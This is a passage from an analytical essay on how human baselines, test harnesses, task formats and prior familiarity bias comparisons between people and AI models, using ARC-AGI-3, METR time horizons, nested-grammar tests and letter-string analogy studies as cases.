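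The games varied a great deal in difficulty. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, while only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the plays ended in a full solution.

The 100% and the 42% are both correct, because the first is a percentage of games and the second is a percentage of plays. The entry rule also makes the 100% less demanding than it sounds. If each person had a 20% chance of finishing a game, there would be a 62% chance that at least two out of ten finished it, which is enough for ARC Prize to accept the game as solvable.

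However, the 42% probably understates what people could have done. Many people who failed a game still completed most of its levels. In bp35, which has nine levels, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more. People also tended to give up early. They had about 20 minutes for each game, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for successful ones. Each solved game earned a $5 bonus, so players could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one.

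Because the baseline leaves out players who got stuck, it can be based on very few people. In sp80, at least ten people completed the first level, but only two completed the sixth, which carries 29% of the game's weight. The baseline for the sixth level is therefore the slower player's result, which depends heavily on chance. It is also probably stricter than a baseline that could include everybody, because the players who got stuck would have needed more moves.

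An AI system that matches the baseline has therefore matched a typical successful player, which is harder than matching a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. It is better to compare a model's score with that figure than with 100%, though people would probably score lower on the harder private games.

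### From under 1% to 100%

The next table shows how scores rose on the semi-private games, the 55 that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The Standard harness carries forward only the model's notes, while the Provider Adapter harness, which ARC Prize added in September, preserves the model's hidden reasoning. The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports the Standard harness scores.

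| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

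Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the Standard harness, by 11 points, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when the harness preserves the model's reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra also played efficiently. ARC Prize reports that the model, at its highest effort setting and with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even once they could win. It now finds that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

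The comparison of moves favours the model in some ways, because a model can work through many possible moves in its reasoning without lowering its score. People can think ahead too, but they were paid for finishing games, not for using fewer moves, so they had little reason to plan when they could just try something. The result shows that Astra needed fewer moves in each game than people did, but it doesn't show that Astra needed less thought.

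### How much the harness hid

One explanation for the jump is that models could already play the games but kept losing track of what they had learned. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves with short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

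The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the whole record exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 grids. People take about 50 moves to finish the sixth level of the game vc33, so a model that took as many moves would lose the start of the level from its record before finishing.

When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither change gave Sol any information about the games. Astra also scored far higher in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness evidently measured, in large part, how well a model copes with losing its own reasoning, which the people in the study did not have to do.

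Astra shows the same pattern at its other effort settings, which control how much it reasons. In the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the setting. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings, including one that ARC Prize labels "none". At that setting, the model presumably has little reasoning to preserve, so the better record of past play may have mattered as much as the preserved reasoning.

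Other harnesses greatly raised the scores of models that had done badly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to the model weights, the harness scored 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's Fable 5 taking over the games where Opus did badly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another harness, Tycho, that scored 100% in July. These results are all from the 25 public games, which the builders could study, and the methods might work less well on the private ones.

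Memory cannot explain the whole rise, because scores also rose sharply within the same type of harness. In the Standard harness, they went from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in four months. ARC Prize had meanwhile reworded its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, but Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5% with the new wording. Better note-taking may explain part of the improvement in the Standard harness. It cannot explain the gap between Sol and Astra when both keep their reasoning, since Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored about 99% on the harder private ones.

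### Did the models learn to adapt?

ARC Prize thinks models have become better at working out unfamiliar games. In the spring, its replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the models noticing what an action did without turning it into a rule. In July, however, Claude Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, and that ARC Prize attributes its lead to stronger logical reasoning.

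GPT-6 Astra went further. In its notes on s5i5, it recorded the length of each moving part and which cell to click to change that length. In its notes on wa30, it tracked the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through the maze in tu93, then added others for fighting guards and predicting where patrols would go. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

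This is good evidence that Astra built a model of each game and corrected it, which is what Ying and colleagues say a novel game should require. A player that only matched pictures to remembered games would have no need to check its predictions. Astra also made too few moves for blind search to be a likely explanation. StochasticGoose, an earlier system that did rely on search, did much worse. It won a preview competition in 2025 using a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

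It is less clear how far the ability extends. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive but considers its robustness the key open question. He expects such models to do best where a program can check the answer. ARC Prize itself says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

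### How near the games were to what models knew

The models may also have done well because the games resembled their training data more than it seemed. The designers tried to avoid this, but they could not check each game against everything a language model was trained on.

In one respect, the games are close to what language models already know. All of them are Python programs that run on the same engine and always respond to the same moves in the same way, and language models have had an enormous amount of practice reading and writing Python. A model can therefore approach an unfamiliar game as a programming task, by writing down a guess at the program and correcting it. Zeng and colleagues' harness does this, and so did Astra when it could run code. The agents that used Python to write programs in Whitespace or Shakespeare did much the same.

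In terms of the layers that Ying and colleagues describe, the rules of each game were new to the models, but they probably already knew in general how such programs work. This would explain why models could go from a very low score to a very high one without any change to their weights. The results of small models fit this explanation less well. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%, respectively. Both companies presumably train their models on plenty of Python, so knowing the language is not enough to do well on the games. If these models played only in the Standard harness, poor memory could account for part of the shortfall.

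A developer could also have made the games much less novel to a model by training it on many imitations. The official leaderboard is meant to exclude such systems, but ARC Prize can't inspect how a commercial model was trained. In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI used similar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which could include training on millions of puzzle games or on none.

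Developers had the means to train models on these games. The 25 public games had been online since March, and ARC Prize released 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing them. ARC Prize also made its game engine public and built it to run at 1,000 frames a second or more. At that speed, simulating a million moves would take about 17 minutes. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the games. For the earlier ARC tests, there was a clue that a model had trained on ARC data, since Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code without being told it.

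ARC Prize (2026) says that keeping games hidden prevents systems from memorizing the test. A model that had memorized only the 25 public games would indeed have little to go on in the other 110. But a developer could still train a model on imitations of the games.

In ARC Prize's own competition, entrants may build systems specifically for these games, which then run offline on the 55 fully private ones. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The team's earlier entry, which won a prize halfway through the competition, used a small open language model that wrote and ran Python. A prepared system can therefore do well on games that neither it nor its makers have seen, so Astra's score on private games does not by itself show that nobody prepared it for this kind of game.

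OpenAI's servers had also handled the semi-private games when ARC Prize tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no sign that OpenAI kept or used the games. Testing Astra on the fully private set would remove the doubt, but ARC Prize could do that safely only if OpenAI let it run the model on ARC Prize's own computers.

Memory is the best-supported explanation for the jump, because experimenters changed the harness while keeping the model the same. Scores also rose within each harness, which shows that the models themselves improved. Outsiders cannot tell whether the models became better at adapting to anything new or mainly at playing small rule-based games, because they cannot see the training data.

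### How new the games are to adults

The paper seems to go too far in saying that limiting the games to core knowledge makes them a test of "innate reasoning rather than acquired knowledge". The evidence against this claim is indirect, because ARC Prize did not vary how much its human players knew about games.

An adult told only that this is a game and that the goal is to win can guess that there is a definite way to win, that the first level will be easy and that what works there will matter later. They also know that losing does little harm, so it is worth trying things. The first level of ls20 gives the player three lives, and tu93 has guards and patrols to avoid. Anyone who has played a few video games knows all this, but an infant's expectations about objects and agents would not cover any of it.

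The controls are probably familiar too. When Dubey and colleagues reversed the arrow keys, players took about a minute longer. A person who had never moved a figure with keys might lose a similar amount of time in an ARC-AGI-3 game. Half of all attempts in that test lasted less than 7.4 minutes, so an extra minute could matter.

The games' rules and goals are probably new to most adults, but their general form is not. The design removes pictures of keys and doors, but people can still use the habits they bring to any video game. Language models have also learned about levels and lives from text.

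These habits aren't enough to win, since more than half of the public plays ended without a full solution. They may still explain some of the differences between people, because experienced players learned faster in the study by Smith and colleagues. ARC Prize recruited adults of various ages and occupations without selecting for experience with puzzles. If participants who rarely play video games finished far fewer than 42% of their attempts, the human baseline would partly measure how much people had played before.

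## How unequal familiarity biases human–AI comparisons

Anyone who compares people with AI has to choose the tasks, the format, the amount of practice and the participants, and these choices can easily favour whichever side has more relevant experience. For example, a human baseline can depend on how many video games the participants have played. Some of these biases favour people and others favour AI, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than the published one.

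### Choosing the tasks

Test makers usually discard some of the tasks they try out, and this alone can create a gap between human and model scores. Suppose people and a model can each solve 100 of 200 candidate tasks, but only 50 of those are the same. Both score 50% on the full set. If the test makers keep only the tasks that people can solve, people score 100% and the model 50%. Keeping only the tasks that the model can solve reverses the scores.

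ARC Prize's rule that at least two people must finish a game filters games in people's favour. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used several such filters. From about 7,500 games on Apple's App Store and Steam, the researchers kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected games that take only a few minutes, produce a score and need no special knowledge of the kind poker requires. Another model wrote a simple version of each of the remaining 100 games, and the researchers played these and asked for corrections until they worked well.

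Each of the 106 human participants played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played every game three times. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score.

That figure is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. Models scored under 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games, and the researchers counted these scores as 1%. On most of the others, models scored 10–30%. A model that scored 20% on 65 games and 1% on the other 35 would have an ordinary average of 13% but a geometric mean of 7%. The overall result therefore depends heavily on the games in which models scored under 1%.

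The filters favour people because highly rated games are mostly ones people enjoy and find easy to learn. Some participants had probably also played the originals. In a separate study, people rated how closely the rules and mechanics of the adapted games matched the originals. The average was 85.6, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games, so anyone who knew the original already knew most of the rules. Models may have been trained on text about these popular games, but they have probably had little practice playing them.

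Ying and colleagues use games that people like because they want to measure human-like general intelligence. They propose to sample from the "Multiverse of Human Games", meaning all the games that people could invent and other people could enjoy. In their view, people design games to prepare for real life, and games cover nearly every human skill, from planning to understanding other people. A player who could learn any human game would therefore have most of the abilities that people need. If researchers sampled from all possible games instead, they would get mostly games that nobody would want to play.

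This is a good argument that the games test skills that matter to people, but it also means the games are closer to human experience than to a model's. The stated aim is to compare AI with people who have "the same level of experience, time, or other resources". Two minutes of play equalizes time in the game, but not the decades of experience that people bring to it. The result shows that these models could not do what people find easy, but it is weaker evidence that they learn more slowly than people would from the same starting point.

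The highest-scoring models in the study included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026, so the 8.5% is a poor guide to what the latest models can do.

Tests made from exams and programming exercises favour models because so much of this material is online. Every exercise in the programming test MBPP has a close equivalent in the training data of Olmo 3. New exercises can also favour models. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, one of its researchers points out that developers can train a model on any kind of task that a program can grade (METR, 2026). To grade automatically without overestimating models, a test maker would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies do.

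METR added tasks that require more judgment in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Testing models on programming and exams still makes sense. If a model can fix a bug because its training included thousands of similar bugs, the bug still gets fixed, and an employer may not care why. The familiarity matters when someone uses the score to predict how well the model will do a different kind of work.

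### Pictures, pauses and tokens

People played the AI GameStore games at 60 frames a second. Models are too slow for that, so the researchers paused the game after every second of play. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots and its own notes, then chose its actions for the next second, divided into five steps of 0.2 seconds.

The pauses gave models a big advantage. Many models took at least 20 minutes to play a two-minute game, or about 10 seconds for each of their 120 decisions. If the game had kept running, such a model would have made only 12 decisions, each based on what the screen had shown 10 seconds earlier.

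The still images and the 0.2-second steps, however, favoured people. The researchers checked whether slow reactions explained the models' low scores by looking separately at games that require little quick coordination, such as puzzles. The models did about as badly on these, so reaction speed is probably not the main reason. The models did worst on games that require a lot of memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

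That result does not rule out that models have trouble reading the pictures. A model that misreads the first screenshot can go wrong for the rest of the game, and this would do the most damage in games where later moves depend on earlier ones. Text versions of the same games would help separate the two problems. When DiG-bench rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, people lost their advantage over AI.

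METR has seen task format make a large difference in office work. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long people need to do them. This length was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for programming, partly because of the models' poor vision. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete programming tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes with a 50% success rate. If the same ratio applied to this model, the length for visual tasks would be 3 to 7 minutes.

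Next-token prediction is a task whose format suits models, because they practise it in pretraining. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, turned it into an online game for 60 people. Players saw a passage from a web page, guessed the next token and then saw the correct one. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 got 56% right, and a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters did better than every player.

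Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, but this practice didn't help. They were right between 26% and 32% of the time, about as often as everyone else. But a modern model makes tens of trillions of such guesses during pretraining, so a few hundred are hardly a fair test of what people could learn.

Tokens may have made the game harder for people, since many are only pieces of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only the tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They don't know how much of this was due to the word pieces themselves, because leaving them out also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

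In a second experiment, 54 people saw two possible next tokens and rated how likely each was by choosing from 11 percentages. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability p that people would give to the correct token. They scored people and models by the average of −log₂ p, so lower is better. An answer that gives the correct token a 50% chance scores 1, while one that gives it a 1% chance scores 6.6, so a few overconfident answers can raise the average a lot.

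People did worse than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Shlegeris and colleagues think this is partly because people are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs, and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

People write far more coherently than GPT-2, so its better predictions in these experiments don't show that it understands English better. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to know how likely all the others are. By the same reasoning, a model that plays badly from screenshots may still be good at working out rules.

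Using different formats for people and models can be fairer than using the same one. ARC Prize shows its games to people as pictures and to models as text, so each gets a familiar format. Whether pausing is fair depends on what the test is for. A paused game can show whether a model plans well, but a driving test that stopped the traffic would leave out much of the difficulty, because drivers have to react in time.

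### Who got to practise

In a sentence that begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", the next word should be "interrupts", not "interrupt", because its subject is "boy". The plural nouns on either side make this easy to get wrong. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested eight language models on sentences of this type. The models did worse than chance on the hardest ones, and people had done better in an earlier experiment.

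Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the human participants had been trained for the test. They had practised on 40 sentences, including examples of every type, and were told after each answer, in both the practice and the test, whether it was right. The models had received only the beginning of each sentence, with no instructions or examples.

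Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on similar sentences, with and without a few correct examples before each question. One example was "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." On the hardest type of sentence, Chinchilla made errors 91.8% of the time with no examples, 19.2% with two and 15.8% with eight. A model a tenth the size erred 24.6% of the time with two examples and 21.6% with eight. With examples, both models did better than the people had.

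Two short sentences could hardly have taught Chinchilla the grammar. Lampinen thinks they mainly made the task clear. Eight examples without nesting worked almost as well, which supports this view. He compares testing a model trained to continue internet text, without giving it context, to "shouting the question at a stranger on the street". Such a model may predict grammatical errors because people make them online. Lampinen searched the training data for sentences with a similar pattern and read 50 of the 181 he found. Of the 43 that were actually nested, at least seven contained clear grammatical errors.

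He also looked again at the human results. When people met the hardest type for the first time after their practice, they were not clearly better than chance. They may have improved during the test, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.063), since only 55 people completed it and each saw this type five times.

The comparison is still not exact, because the people read Italian and had to spot mistakes, while the models read English and had to choose between two verbs. But Lampinen's results show that the models' failure without examples was not evidence that they couldn't handle the grammar.

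Examples are a good way to make the comparison fairer if the question is what people and models can do once they understand the task. If the question is how well they do when they first see it, removing the people's practice would make more sense. Lampinen's reanalysis suggests that people might then be guessing on the hardest sentences, in which case both people and models would do badly on them.

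Lampinen calls both original choices reasonable. Psychologists train participants so that nobody fails because they misunderstood the instructions. Researchers who test language models often leave out examples because they want to know what a model can do without help. The problem arises only when someone compares the two results. It may be smaller for current chatbots, which developers have trained to follow instructions, than it was for Chinchilla.

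### Newcomers and maintainers

METR's estimates of what AI can do depend directly on which people it tests. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR calculates it from this formula:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people take to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The function σ converts a number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%, so a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose length equals its time horizon.

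Only the ratio of h to t matters. If the people METR hired had taken twice as long on every task, the same results would have doubled every model's time horizon, even though no model had improved.

METR checked how much familiarity with the code could matter by giving outside contractors real work from one of its own software projects. The project's maintainers, who knew the code, did the same work. Completion times for both groups are available for four jobs. A score of 1 means the maintainers would have accepted the contractor's work without changes.

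| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |

(The contractor did a slightly different version of the third job.)

Issue 11 involved writing simple comments in ten files. Three AI models from 2024 failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at it, which is less surprising for a task that takes an hour and a half than for one that takes five minutes. In general, the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. METR concludes that time horizons correspond more closely to the work of someone new to a project.

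The contractors and the models were new to the project in different ways. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques and had to look them up. The models were very familiar with these but had trouble with the larger context of the code. A job that needed an obscure tool but little knowledge of the project would take contractors a long time but might be easy for a model.

If maintainers were always 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 would shrink to between 16 and 58 minutes of a maintainer's time. This almost certainly exaggerates the effect, because METR designs most of its test tasks to need little background knowledge, and the four jobs all came from one project. But the contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, so a typical programmer might be slower, which would make the time horizons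 longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Like the model, such a person starts without knowing the project, so contractors are a fairer comparison than maintainers. A company that wants to replace an experienced maintainer should therefore expect less from a model than its time horizon suggests.

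METR's human times also include time that has little to do with the task. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of many short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of a ten-minute task is spent this way, a model that completes it gets credit for ten minutes of work when the task itself takes five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that human time is generally a good guide to how hard a task is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The time spent on instructions and submission may be one reason for the kink.

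The choice of people affects the estimated rate of progress much less than it affects the time horizons themselves. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, the time horizons of old and new models are too long by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an error as large as the typical difference between people changed time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would mean a time horizon anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

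The doubling time could be wrong if the error in human completion times depended on task length. Suppose time horizons grew from 10 minutes to 10 hours in three years, doubling about every 6.1 months. Suppose also that METR gave the ten-hour tasks to people who work twice as fast as those who did the short ones. The people who did the short tasks would have needed 20 hours for the long ones, so the true doubling time would be about 5.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the published data and has asked METR for more.

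Long tasks have become a bigger problem as models have improved. METR now describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks on its time horizon page. According to the January note, most of the longer tasks lack human baselines, so METR relies on estimates. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, includes tasks that METR estimates would take people much longer than those in the original set.

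Time estimates can bring back the bias that using contractors was meant to avoid, because the estimators may know the work too well. In one set of programming problems, METR found that the estimates for the easiest problems were shorter than the times its contractors took.

Readers can judge such effects only if researchers report whom they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people tested, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. It also calls for details of the resources people could use and how their test differed from the model's.

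These details can matter even for a simple task. The 60 people who guessed tokens for Shlegeris and colleagues were staff or advisors of the researchers' own lab, or members of a Facebook group. Some of them presumably knew far more about language models than the average reader does, yet they still did worse than the models. For a game, though, qualifications would not be enough, because a degree is weak evidence that someone can pick up a new video game. Asking participants a few questions about the games they play would be more informative.

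### What a failure proves

If a model fails a test after researchers have dealt with these problems as well as they can, they still have to decide whether it lacks the ability or only failed to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction linguists make between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do in a particular situation. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on something. They apparently know that things fall, but can't control their hands well enough to show it.

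Firestone draws three rules for a fair comparison from experiments with image-recognition networks:

- **Give the machine human limits.** People can't see the tiny changes to a picture that make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, the changes had to be larger to fool the networks, and the cat began to look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
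- **Give people the machine's limits.** One network labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a version that suits it.** People can recognize an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but suddenly fail when the piece gets slightly smaller. Networks seemed to get worse gradually until researchers used pieces chosen for the networks, which then showed the same sudden drop.

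Researchers already make such allowances for people, sometimes without making them for models. METR uses only successful human attempts to estimate how long a task takes. This is sensible because people sometimes gave up out of boredom or because they were interrupted, and the pay scheme encouraged them to abandon hard tasks and move on. But if METR scored its contractors the way it scores models, the contractors' time horizon would be only about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to 8 hours per task.

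But some people surely failed because the task was too hard, and leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. For Claude Opus 4.5, this would mean about 6 to 7 hours instead of 4 hours 49 minutes. ARC Prize's baseline has a similar bias because it leaves out players who got stuck.

Counting failed human attempts can also bias the comparison. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, compares models with people's actual success rate and finds that the time horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's usual method. This approach treats every human failure as a lack of ability, even failures caused by the pay scheme, so it probably makes people look less capable than they are.

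Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation". ARC Prize's announcement that "Humans score 100%" could encourage this mistake, since most individual plays fell short of a full solution. Lampinen recommends testing people on the same tasks instead of assuming they would succeed. When he added another level of nesting to the hardest sentences, Chinchilla's error rate rose to 38.7%. People had made more errors than that on the easier version, so Chinchilla's error rate isn't proof that it doesn't understand the grammar.

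Allowances can also go too far if they let a defender of AI blame every failure on the prompt, the pictures or the harness, because then no result could count against a model. Lampinen mentions that critics have similarly called claims about competence in linguistics unfalsifiable.

The complaint loses much of its force if its defender names an obstacle and the model still does poorly without it. OpenAI identified the harness as an obstacle for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and changed it. The changes nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, but Sol still missed most of the points, so the harness could not fully explain its low score.

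Some machine failures remain after every reasonable allowance for differences between machines and people. Firestone describes a 2018 study in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, a distinction even ducklings can learn. All nine performed at about chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still not clearly better than chance after a million. The researchers had ruled out poor visual acuity as an explanation. The networks chose between the same two answers as people did, and the shapes were not designed to suit people.

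Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked something that people have, but he allows that a better test could still prove him wrong. His conclusion applies to a particular type of network from 2018, not to the models of 2026.

Fair tests of language models have also had mixed results. Lampinen describes a study in which models had to work out which properties one thing inherits from another while ignoring distracting information. A few examples improved their answers, as they had with the nested sentences. But the benefit varied between models and depended on whether a misleading shortcut pointed to a different answer.

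## Test designs that control for prior experience

A model that does badly on an unfamiliar task might do just as badly on a familiar version, in which case unfamiliarity isn't the problem. Researchers can check this by giving both versions to people and models and comparing how far each group's scores fall. They can also hide what is familiar about a task, use material that hardly anyone has seen, or test what a player has worked out about a game's rules.

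### Comparing drops

The usual and altered versions of a task should need the same reasoning, as with addition in base 10 and base 9. Wu and colleagues expect a model with a general method to do about equally well on both, and a model whose method fits only the usual conditions to do worse on the altered one. Testing people on the same pair helps to show whether the altered version is harder. If a confusing format lowers a test-taker's scores on both versions by the same amount, subtracting one score from the other removes its effect.

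But subtraction is only one way to compare two drops. Suppose that people's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and a model's from 50% to 40%. (These scores are invented.)

| Measure | People | Model | Who lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Share of the original score lost | 11% | 20% | The model |
| Errors | Doubled, from 10% to 20% | Up by a fifth, from 50% to 60% | People |
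| Odds of a correct answer | From 9 to 1 down to 4 to 1 | From 1 to 1 down to 2 to 3 | People |

All four calculations are correct, but they support three different conclusions. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the scores can therefore choose the conclusion. The choice of measure matters much less when only one side's score falls, because every measure then gives the same answer.

Scores near 0% or 100% can also hide how much altering a puzzle affects performance. A model that solves only 4% of the familiar puzzles can lose at most four percentage points, so it may look less affected than people who lose ten. People may solve nearly every puzzle in both versions even if the altered one takes them twice as long. Measuring time or effort as well as accuracy can reveal this added difficulty, as the length of o1's reasoning did for the rarer kind of acronym.

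### The dispute over letter strings

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy. One kind was letter puzzles, such as what i j k l should change to if a b c d changes to a b c e. Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 scored above the average of 57 students on most types of letter puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

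The alphabet appears in its usual order all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have relied on that order to solve letter puzzles. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) by shuffling the alphabet and using steps of two letters instead of one. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then varied the amount of shuffling by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. They also tried replacing the alphabet with a list of symbols, and they supplied the new alphabet with each puzzle.

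People did about equally well with every alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse when the alphabet wasn't the normal one, most of all when it was made of symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the normal one, people solved 75.3% of the puzzles, GPT-3 solved 48.8% and GPT-4 solved 45.2%.

Puzzles that are too hard for both people and models can hide a difference between them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) added up to three complications to letter-string puzzles, such as reversing the second string or putting distracting letters between the others. With three complications, people solved only 26.0% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 19.5%, and shuffling the alphabet made little difference to either score. From these results alone, one might conclude that GPT-4 handled unfamiliar alphabets as well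 as people did.

The same study also used a kind of puzzle that Webb and his colleagues had invented, in which the solver has to find the pattern in a three-by-three grid of digits and fill in the one blank cell. Lewis and Mitchell either moved the blank from its usual place at the bottom right or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
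| Blank moved | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank took GPT-4 from 9.5 points ahead of people to 29.4 points behind them. A different scale cannot reverse this result, because people's scores did not fall.

It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused the drop. The symbols made the grids look strange, yet they hardly affected performance. (The symbol version left out puzzles in which the digits count up or down, so the comparison is not exact.) The position of the blank may matter to a language model for a reason other than unfamiliarity. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which pretraining teaches a model to predict, but when it comes earlier, the model has to work out the missing piece from what follows it. People see the whole grid at once, so the two versions are probably more alike for them.

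### Does the altered alphabet test counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), Webb, Holyoak and Lu made a similar objection to the letter puzzles. They argued that a solver working with a shuffled alphabet has to count to find each letter's position, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. GPT-4 could identify the distance between two letters in such an alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

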